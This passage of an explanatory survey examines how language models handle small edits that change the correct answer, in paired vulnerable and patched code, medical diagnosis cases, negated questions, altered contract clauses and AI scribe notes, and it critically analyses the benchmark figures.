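The net score is the share of flawed functions that a model flags minus the share of patched functions that it flags. It is calculated like the selectivity score for everyday requests, on which nine of the ten models scored above 0.6. On these functions, Grok 4.3 scores 0.22, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.16 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.09. Qwen3-8B has more correct pairs than Claude but also far more reversed ones, so its net score is lower, at 0.10.

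Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. Of all 68 models, 64 gave the two functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each function independently. The verdict therefore depends largely on the code the two versions share, and often stays the same after the patch.

For six of the open models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the flawed function in each pair from the numbers that the model computes internally while reading the code. It was right for 78% of the pairs of functions with similar lengths, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word counts. The models' own verdicts ranked the functions correctly at most 57% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. The internal numbers evidently contained information about the patch that did not affect the verdicts. That information could be a surface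 cue rather than an understanding of the fix, because the classifier's signal followed the code that patches add.

Errors in the collections also lower the scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one study that found 20 to 71% of the labels in earlier collections were inaccurate, and another that found many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A model cannot detect such a flaw from the function alone. A patched function may also contain a second, unfixed flaw, in which case flagging it would be correct.

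However, a model can label both functions correctly for the wrong reason, as with the equivalence pairs. *VulInstruct* (2025) therefore counts a flaw as found only if the model's explanation also matches the known flaw. Another model judges whether they match.

### The best paired scores

*TREAT* (2025) reports the highest paired score on PrimeVul, with GPT-4.1 getting 90.8% of pairs right. This is hard to reconcile with the study's results on single PrimeVul functions, where the highest accuracy was 69.5%, by Claude Sonnet 4. A model that labels both functions correctly in 90.8% of pairs must be right about at least 90.8% of the individual functions. The paired task may have used different functions or asked the question in an easier way, for example by showing both versions together. Without an explanation, the figure is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can recognise a patch.

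Ceka and colleagues improved the scores by changing the instructions without changing the model. An AI agent repeatedly rewrote the program that prepares each function for the detector and interprets its output, using feedback from 202 pairs. They tested the result on 430 PrimeVul pairs that the agent had not seen. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.8 points and reached 2.9 times its original score, which implies a rise from about 14% to about 39% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 gained 14.7 points, from roughly 21% to 36%, with instructions developed for an older Claude model. Despite these large gains, both models still got more than half of the pairs wrong.

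Wu and colleagues reached 79.1% on a different set of pairs, built from 850 fixes to Linux, by asking a narrower question. Their system, BugStone, has a language model turn a known fix into a rule and then judge whether another piece of code breaks it. For the 2016 fix, the rule is that a request for a work queue may fail, so the code must check the result before using it. Checking code against one rule is easier than deciding whether a function contains any security flaw, because the model is given a specific error to look for.

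### Why the same models find real bugs

Language models do find real bugs in large programs. Wu and colleagues used BugStone with 135 rules to check the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It flagged 22,568 possible violations. The researchers checked 400 of them by hand and confirmed 246. Ceka and colleagues mention two critical flaws in the programming language PHP that became public in October 2026, after AI-assisted research had uncovered a 14-year-old memory error.

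Ceka and colleagues also describe mixed results for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shown that its model could discover previously unknown vulnerabilities, but in April 2026 a security company reported that it struggled to distinguish flawed functions from patched ones in PrimeVul.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Someone searching for bugs can discard false alarms and count each confirmed bug as a success. In a paired test, a false alarm on the patched function cancels the success on the flawed one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the flawed functions but also 84% of the patched ones.

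Many tests of bug finding measure only the first of these rates. Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 seven pieces of C++ with typical beginners' mistakes. The models identified all seven problems, though GPT-4 explained one only partly. They did less well on security flaws. For example, only Claude fully recognised the danger of a zip bomb, a small archive that expands until it fills the disk. All the code in the study contained bugs, so it did not measure how often the models raise false alarms about correct code.

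False alarms matter more in practice because most code is not flawed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions have a security flaw. At the rates above, GPT-5.2 would flag 9 of those 10 along with about 830 of the other 990. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many ordinary functions have none of the risky operations that made the flaws possible and that remain in patched functions. Even so, a programmer would have to check far too many alarms to find the 9 real flaws.

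BugStone avoids much of this work by narrowing the search. For the work queue rule, a conventional program found 197 places in the kernel that request such a queue. The language model flagged 10 of them, so a person had to check only those 10. Manual review confirmed 4 and rejected 6 as false alarms.

BugStone's alarms were also less reliable in the kernel, where 246 out of 400 (61.5%) were correct, than in the researchers' own test, where 92.2% were correct. This is probably because the test was built from known bugs, so a much larger share of its code was flawed.

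A programmer who wants to know whether a particular patch removed a flaw cannot benefit from many attempts in this way. The question is about one function, and a model that flags both the original and the patched version gives no useful answer. The paired scores are more relevant to that decision than the number of bugs that models have found. A later section examines how well people review code themselves.

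## Medical cases in which one finding changes the diagnosis

Many illnesses share symptoms, so a diagnosis can depend on a single detail. Two patients may both have sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and differ only in that one has had a collapsed lung before and the other a blood clot. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes that physicians learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or altered. A language model that skips this step can make a familiar-pattern error by giving the diagnosis that fits the rest of the description.

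### One patient with two histories

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, the patient is a 22-year-old male smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, with a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax, a lung that collapses because air has leaked into the space around it.

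In the original version, the man has had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is that he has another. The only change in the edited version is that he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis is then a pulmonary embolism, meaning that part of such a clot has travelled to the lungs and blocked an artery there. The model in the published example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

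Chen and colleagues made the pairs in four steps:

1. They started with DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients, each with a list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities. They kept patients whose correct diagnosis was less than half a percentage point away from its closest competitor.
2. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person description, although the published example still reads like a completed form.
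3. A language model picked out the one phrase that best supported the correct diagnosis over the competitor. It replaced that phrase with a finding of similar importance that is typical of the competitor, and left the rest of the text alone.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each edited case together with its new diagnosis. A pair stayed in the set if at least two of them agreed that the text supported that diagnosis.

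### The Bias Trap Rate

The main score in MedEinst is the Bias Trap Rate. It counts only pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly, and gives the share of these in which the model keeps the old diagnosis after the edit:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs with the original correct and the old diagnosis kept / pairs with the original correct

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 pairs of cases and gets 500 of the originals right. For the edited versions of those 500, it keeps the old diagnosis 250 times, gives the new correct one 150 times and names a third disease 100 times. Its Bias Trap Rate is 250/500, or 50%. Its baseline accuracy, the share of all originals it diagnosed correctly, is also 50%. Its robust accuracy, the share of all pairs in which it diagnosed both versions correctly, is 15%.

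GPT-5's scores are close to this example. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and asked each to reason step by step. The table shows results for eight of them, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kept the old diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Switched to the new diagnosis | Named a third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
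| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 41.8 |

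Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest baseline accuracy and also high trap rates. The last two columns make this doubtful. GPT-5 switched to the new diagnosis about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. Its trap rate is higher because it seldom named a third disease, an error that doesn't count as falling into the trap. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the 15 models, yet it diagnosed both versions correctly in only 3.2% of pairs.

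Every model in the table gave the old diagnosis more often than the new one, which is better evidence of familiar-pattern errors. If the models had been guessing between the two diseases, they would have chosen each about equally often. In the cases where it named either disease, GPT-5 chose the old one 64% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%.

The low baseline accuracy comes at least partly from the first construction step. Chen and colleagues describe the original cases as typical presentations, but they selected patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. This helps because replacing one finding should then be enough to change which diagnosis is more probable, but it also makes the scores a poor measure of how often models misdiagnose ordinary patients.

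### What the models did with the finding

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of three models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-5 itself) into three types, and human experts checked a subset. In the chest pain case, a model could ignore the finding by never mentioning the earlier clot. It could analyse the finding too little by mentioning the clot but diagnosing a pneumothorax without considering what the clot implies. Or it could explain the finding away by inventing a reason why the clot fits a pneumothorax.

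Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding in just over 35% of its errors. They also give figures of 43% for analysing the finding too little and 22% for explaining it away. They describe these two figures as shares of the cases in which the model mentioned the finding, but they are probably shares of all errors, because the three figures add up to about 100%.

On either reading, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in almost two thirds of its errors. That fits poorly with the study's explanation that strong models filter out unexpected evidence before reasoning about it. GPT-5 more often gave the finding too little weight than filtered it out, much as some models identified a request as impossible but planned it anyway.

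Irrelevant findings can also change a model's diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed or altered unrelated entries in patient descriptions, such as skin rashes. In some hernia cases, removing the rash entries moved a model away from skin diseases and allergies and back towards a hernia. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) instead gave models altered medical evidence and concluded that the models arguably put too much emphasis on being faithful to it, at the expense of safety.

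### How sound the pairs are

Language models wrote and screened the MedEinst cases, so the cases need an outside check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make small edits that would change the answer to a medical question, and some of the edits failed. One successful edit doubled a factor in a formula, which raised the starting dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. One failed edit changed a demographic detail but left the answer the same. Other failed edits changed too many details or asserted the new answer without supporting it.

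Four experienced physicians checked 1,500 of the MedEinst pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether both cases were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs were valid, and they revised or removed the rest.

The reported 96.1% cannot be the share of pairs that passed all seven questions, which is the stated definition of a valid pair, because one question had a pass rate of only 94.3%. The figure may be an average or follow a looser rule. Still, the physicians evidently objected to few pairs. If about 4 to 6% of the 3,883 unchecked pairs are also faulty, that is roughly 150 to 220 pairs, far too few to explain trap rates of around 50%.

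A valid pair can still have a debatable answer. The three screening models had to judge whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, not whether the old one had become wrong. In the chest pain case, the patient's smoking and family history still point to a pneumothorax, and an earlier clot doesn't rule one out. A doctor would order a scan to look for both. The edit to this case only makes one diagnosis more probable than the other, whereas changing "big" to "small" in the trophy sentence leaves only one sensible reading.

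The study also has no human trap rate, because the physicians judged whether the diagnoses were appropriate and did not make their own. They might have kept the old diagnosis fairly often too. The trap rates are good evidence that models give too little weight to a changed finding when judged against the answer key, but not that they do so more than doctors. The later section on remedies covers the diagnostic agent that Chen and colleagues propose to reduce these errors.

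### Pairs written by clinicians

Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, avoided model-written cases. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, in the words a patient or parent might use. They changed as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis, for example by replacing a symptom, making it more severe or changing when it began. The models included newer ones than MedEinst's:

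| Model | Original correct (%) | Both correct (%) | Edited version wrong after a correct original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 27.2 | 50.4 |

Adewuyi and colleagues call the last column the Bias Trap Rate, but their formula counts every wrong answer to the edited case, not only the old diagnosis. By that measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would both have scored about 71% on MedEinst. The drop to 26% for their successors may overstate the improvement, because the two test sets contain different cases. Those in MamaBench may be clearer, since nobody selected them for being close calls.

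It is also uncertain how many MamaBench errors come from sticking to the old diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues publish full counts only for GPT-4o with access to clinical reference texts. In its basic configuration, it diagnosed 155 originals correctly and got 61 of their edited versions wrong (39%). It misdiagnosed the other 62 originals and got 26 of their edited versions wrong (42%). If the model had often carried its first diagnosis over to the edited case, errors should have been more common after a correct original. The counts show no such pattern, although differences in difficulty could hide some of the effect, because a hard pair tends to cause errors in both versions.

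Some errors may be unrelated to the edited finding. *Compared to What?* (2026) made two kinds of change to 919 exam cases, one to test the influence of a detail such as the patient's gender and one harmless change for comparison. Answers changed at similar rates for both, around 15%. MamaBench has no such comparison.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked the answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports in its subtitle that "same-provider judges and human raters change apparent safety". Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company as the judge, which is a reason for caution about its small lead.

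### The patient without a brain

An earlier test, mARC-QA, includes scores for physicians. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote its 100 multiple-choice questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each question suggests a familiar medical response but contains a reason not to give it.

One question describes an unusually drowsy patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding more likely. In exam questions this combination often means a brain bleed, and the usual response is a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly and, according to the question, no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The correct option is to ask for more information, such as how long the patient has been drowsy. GPT-4o argued that there might be a bleed because the patient's brain activity recording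 was abnormal, although a patient without a brain could not have a normal one.

In another question, a blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 chose to repeat the measurement and claimed that it can be taken on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best models at the time were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%. Each model ran 15 times, with prompts that included examples of step-by-step reasoning. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

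Kim and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident. They measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer across the 15 runs, which differed only by a few days in the patient's age. Even the best models often gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. For example, on the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Asking it again would not have exposed those eight errors.

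Kim and colleagues argue that these results are also evidence against flaws in the questions, because flawed questions should make a model's answers vary. That is true of ambiguous questions but not of a wrong answer key, which would cause a model that consistently gave the right answer to be marked wrong every time. However, Kim and colleagues inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaws.

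Unlike MedEinst, mARC-QA has no paired items. For example, it does not repeat the drowsiness question with a patient who has a brain. About half of the questions offer the option of seeking more information, and a model that tends to choose this option could do well on many of them even if it missed what makes the case unusual.

Newer models have closed the gap with the physicians. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, ran the same 100 questions on later models at their highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and neither it nor GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. The more recent reasoning models' confidence also matched their accuracy better. The comparison is rough because there were only five physicians, so the average for physicians could plausibly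 be anywhere from 55 to 75%. The questions are also public, and later models may have seen them in training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC-QA but kept the old diagnosis in 61% of the relevant MedEinst pairs. The kind of finding may explain the difference. A patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, so a model that reasons through the case can reject the familiar answer by logic alone. An earlier clot only changes how likely each diagnosis is, so a model has to weigh it against the rest of the description.

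### When the correct option is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. In their example, the replaced option was "Reassurance". After a clinician checked every edited question, 68 remained for which "None of the other answers" was correct.

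All six models did worse on the edited versions of these 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9 to 42.6%. For the other three models, the study's text and its table disagree about which figure belongs to which model:

| Model | Reasoning model | Fall according to the text (points) | Fall according to the table (points) |
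|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 33.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 26.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models' scores dropped least on either reading. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same, so a drop suggests pattern matching.

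The edited questions require somewhat different reasoning. A model can answer the original question by finding one option better than the others, but to answer the edited one it must rule out every remaining option, which is harder when several treatments are defensible. The clinician did not confirm "None of the other answers" as correct for 32 of the 100 edited questions, so removing the best option often fails to leave a clear answer. Models may also choose this option less often because it is seldom correct in the exams they have learned from. Replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" in the same questions would have shown how much the wording alone matters.

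*From Small to Large* (2026) provides further evidence that answer choices help models. Twelve recent models answered medical questions with and without the choices. Two MedGemma medical models lost the most without them, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Recognising a correct answer on a list is evidently easier than producing it, and Bedi and colleagues removed the correct answer that a model could have recognised.

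The strongest models could reconstruct the question from the answer choices alone about 25% of the time. They may have memorised the questions, or the choices may have revealed what the question was about. Memorisation would not necessarily hurt a model in the test by Bedi and colleagues, though. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer could use its absence from the choices to select "None of the other answers".

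The study shows that a high MedQA score can depend on the usual format. This matters more now that the ordinary version no longer distinguishes between models. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has archived its MedQA ranking because almost all recent models score over 95%. But the drops in score do not measure how often a model misses a change in a patient's condition, and the study gives no scores for physicians on the edited questions.

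### Records of real patients

Paired tests are difficult to build from real records because each patient has only one history. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2026) edited hospital records from intensive care patients, changing one detail at a time, such as heart rate, blood pressure or age. Models then predicted the patient's risk of death and length of stay from the original and edited notes. The models differed substantially in how consistently, and by how much, they adjusted their predictions. *DeVisE* can show whether a prediction moves in a sensible direction but not whether the new prediction is correct, because nobody knows what would have happened if the patient's heart rate had been different.

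Models also make errors with unedited records. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models in a realistic health-record system, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor (a type of drug that reduces stomach acid), although the patient's chart listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 reported chart contents more reliably, and the researchers attribute its lead to looking up more of the record rather than to better medical knowledge. The example does not show whether Claude followed a familiar pattern or failed to read the entry.

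Newer models still have difficulty when a health record does not settle the question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports separate scores for questions whose answer is yes, questions whose answer is no, and questions for which the record is ambiguous or lacks the information. All 16 models scored lower on the "no" and unsettled questions than on the "yes" questions. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 0.70 out of 1.

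*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, however, cites work by Brodeur and colleagues in which a reasoning model outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions, including some based on real emergency department cases. This is compatible with the MedEinst results because the usual diagnosis for a set of symptoms is correct in most emergency cases, so a model that relies on it will do well on average. Its errors will mostly affect the few patients for whom one finding points to a different diagnosis.

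A correct diagnosis can also come from incomplete work. *KlinikeBench* (2026) requires a model to ask the necessary questions and order the right tests as well as name the disease. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the 333 cases correctly but completed only 29.4% in full. If a model never asks about the decisive finding, its diagnosis will be right only when the patient has the usual disease.

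## Negation, exceptions and altered clauses in documents

One small word in a contract can decide who pays. Under the clause "The seller pays for damage in transit unless the buyer chose the carrier", the buyer bears the loss if glassware breaks in the van of a carrier the buyer chose. Changing "unless" to "if" would make the seller pay for the same breakage.

| Who chose the carrier? | Who bears the loss with "unless"? | Who bears the loss with "if"? |
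|---|---|---|
| The buyer | The buyer | The seller |
| The seller | The seller | The buyer, unless another term or the general law says otherwise |

(The table ignores insurance and any claim against the carrier.)

Other small words can have a similar effect:

| Edit | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing "not" | The deposit is not refundable. | The deposit is refundable. | A customer who cancels gets the deposit back. |
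| "except" to "including" | The policy covers water damage, except floods. | The policy covers water damage, including floods. | The insurer pays for a flood, not the owner. |
| Removing "only" | The shop accepts only unopened returns. | The shop accepts unopened returns. | The rule no longer excludes opened goods. |
| "and" to "or" | The customer may cancel if the delivery is late and incomplete. | The customer may cancel if the delivery is late or incomplete. | The customer may cancel a complete delivery that arrives late. |

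Suppose the "unless" version of the carrier clause is standard in this trade, and a model reads the "if" version and answers that the buyer bears the loss. It may have misread "if", or it may have made a familiar-pattern error by falling back on the standard clause. A tester can distinguish the two by making the same edit in a clause that has no standard version, such as an invented rule about who pays for broken lanterns in a game. If the model gets only the contract wrong, it probably relied on the standard clause, but if it also gets the game wrong, it has trouble with the word itself. Many tests do not include this comparison.

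### Questions with "not" in them

Researchers have often tested negation with short sentences or questions. For *This is not a Dataset* (2023), García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues produced about 400,000 true or false sentences, roughly two thirds of which contained a negation. The largest open models of the time, which had no reasoning mode, judged affirmative sentences well but struggled with negative ones. Extra training on negative sentences raised their scores, but they still did not handle negation reliably in general. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Training models to follow instructions reduced this problem.

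Newer models still make such errors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to existing ones. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models and counted how often each one changed its answer after the negation, using only questions whose original version it had answered correctly. The table turns their results around and shows how often five of the models repeated the old answer, in per cent:

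| Model | Real facts: PopQA | Real facts: RippleEdits | Invented facts: PhantomWiki | Invented facts: SynthWorlds | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8 | 55.2 | 29.9 | 57.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 65.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.6 | 47.5 | 36.7 | 75.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 67.8 | 71.1 |

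The average also includes two sets of questions about images for every model except Llama, which accepts only text. The description of the evaluation doesn't specify a reasoning setting for any model.

Questions about invented facts help to show whether the models were recalling familiar facts or having trouble with the negation. PhantomWiki, for example, includes a question about who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera, a fictional person. Models cannot have learned the answer in training, so they have to find it in a text supplied with the question. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 repeated themselves more often, on average, on questions about invented facts than on questions about real ones. They should have done so much less often if they had mainly been recalling familiar facts, so much of the failure seems to be trouble with the negation itself. The SynthWorlds figures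 are less certain than the others because that set has only about 420 test pairs.

Memory may still add to the problem. The six open models in the study repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and a model is often confident about facts it has seen many times. But a model can also be confident because the supplied text is clear, so this result does not show whether memory contributes.

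The questions are also unusual. People ask what colour a shirt is, but hardly ever what colour it is not, and a person might take the "not" for a typing error. Yoon and colleagues give no scores for people in their main results. They discarded 17% of their questions as ungrammatical, ambiguous or unintentionally changed, most often because of the word "never". GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, decided which to discard, and three of the researchers checked a sample. Contracts use "not" in ordinary sentences such as "The deposit is not refundable", so a model that repeats "Madrid" half the time will not necessarily misread half of all contracts.

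A model can register the "not" and still answer wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found parts of open models that process negation correctly, but later parts favour a simple shortcut and override them. Switching off those later parts greatly improved the models' answers.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy depending on whether a sentence expresses the same negation with a prefix, as in "invalid", or with the word "not". A model could therefore interpret "not valid" in one part of a contract differently from "invalid" in another, even though the two mean the same thing.

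### Finding an altered clause

Reviewing a contract is usually harder than answering a question about one sentence, because nobody has pointed out which sentence matters. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dispute between the Perini Corporation and a casino that shows what a missed detail can cost. The contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, a clause in which the parties give up claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. Perini became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

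The CLAUSE test contains over 7,500 altered contracts, most of them commercial agreements and non-disclosure agreements from two public collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the edits. Some make a contract contradict itself, and others bring it into conflict with US law. One of the smallest changes "agree to act in good faith" to "agree to attempt to act in good faith". According to the answer key, this weakens a duty that California's commercial code imposes on the parties. Other edits rewrite whole passages, so the results do not measure how often models miss a single changed word.

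A second Gemini model screened the edits. Three language-processing researchers then checked a sample and accepted 98.6% of it. A legal expert confirmed that the types of edit were realistic, but the study does not describe a lawyer checking individual contracts.

In the first task, a model had to say whether there were any discrepancies. About half of the contracts had been altered. The table shows results for commercial contracts in which the edit made a legal duty vague, like the one about good faith. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

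| Model | Altered contracts flagged (%) | Unaltered contracts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 82 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest F1 of the four, 0.64, because it flags almost everything, which is also why GPT-5.2 did well on security flaws. Its verdict therefore doesn't help determine whether someone has altered the contract.

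The last two rows are odd because GPT-4o mini flagged unaltered contracts far more often than altered ones. A model that overlooked every edit would flag both equally often. The way the researchers presented or labelled the contracts may explain the difference. They write that the models received both the original and the altered documents for this task, but they don't make clear whether a model saw the two together. A real contract can also contain discrepancies of its own, so "yes" can be a correct answer for an unaltered one. The first task is therefore weak evidence about what models notice.

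The third task is more informative because the model had to quote the problematic sentences. With no example in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 50% of the same kind of edit, Gemini 2.0 Flash 56%, Llama 83% and GPT-4o mini 90%. According to the study's text, adding an example reduced missed edits and increased false alarms, but its table mostly shows the opposite, so the table's two columns may be swapped. If they are, the four models missed between 68% and 92%, so each model missed at least half of these edits either way.

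All four models are smaller or older than the strongest ones of 2026, and the study does not give a reasoning setting. CLAUSE also asks models to find problems, not to apply the clauses, so it cannot show why a model missed "attempt to". The model may have read the usual duty of good faith instead, which would be a familiar-pattern error, or it may not have examined the sentence closely. Comparing the contract with its template, as a later section describes, would reveal the added words without any legal knowledge.

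### Explaining what the change does

After noticing the added words, a reviewer must also see that a party who tried and failed to act in good faith could now claim to have kept its promise, and that the law may impose the full duty anyway. Roy Choudhury and colleagues measured this separately by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the four models under test, rate the models' explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores were between 3.5 and 4.4 for clarity but only between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness.

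The models did worst at naming the law that an edit violated. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the answer key in less than 14% of cases. This score probably understates its ability, because the key lists only one law for each edit, chosen by the model that wrote the edit, and a contract term can conflict with more than one. The models also had to cite the law from memory, whereas a lawyer would look it up.

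A clear explanation can still be incomplete, which matters to a user who cannot check the law. For the carrier clause, a model might correctly report that "if" has replaced "unless" and that this changes the conditions for liability, without explaining that the seller will now have to pay for the glassware.

### Clinical notes that record the opposite

An AI scribe turns a conversation between a clinician and a patient into a draft note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. The diagnostic tests in the previous section give a model an accurate description of a patient, but a scribe can get the description itself wrong by recording a symptom as absent when the patient has it.

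Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They do not name the products or the models that run them. A language model searched the notes for eleven kinds of error, including statements turned into their opposite, and then searched again for any other kind. Two models from different companies reviewed each suspected error and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

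The search for reversed statements produced 167 suspected errors that seemed important enough to check, and 24 remained after review. In one case, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note says the patient denied both.

The 24 errors affected at most 4.2% of the notes. If all 167 suspected errors were real, they affected at most about 30%. The search may also have missed other reversals. The count depends heavily on the standard of proof. On a sample of suspected errors of all kinds, the same model confirmed 9% when told to reject what it could and 79% when told to review as a clinician might before signing. Two clinicians who looked at 13 of the rejected errors judged all of them to be real, which suggests that the strict count is too low.

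Two other errors in the study resemble the edits in the contract examples. In one, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed, which turns an "or" into an "and". In another consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb spica, a type of splint, then said "not a thumb spica" and chose a brace, but notes from two products recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues classify this error separately because the clinician proposed the splint and then withdrew it, but the effect on the record is the same as dropping the "not".

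The study includes no notes written by clinicians for the same consultations, so it does not show whether AI scribes reverse statements more often than clinicians do. The researchers also sell tools for evaluating AI systems, although they did not use them in the study.

Evidence from real clinics is less specific. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The survey asked about accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A false denial could fall under more than one of these, so the pilot gives no separate rate for reversals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, who found unsupported statements in 1.47% of 12,999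 sentences from AI-written notes. They judged 44% of those statements serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. These figures cover all unsupported statements, not only reversals.

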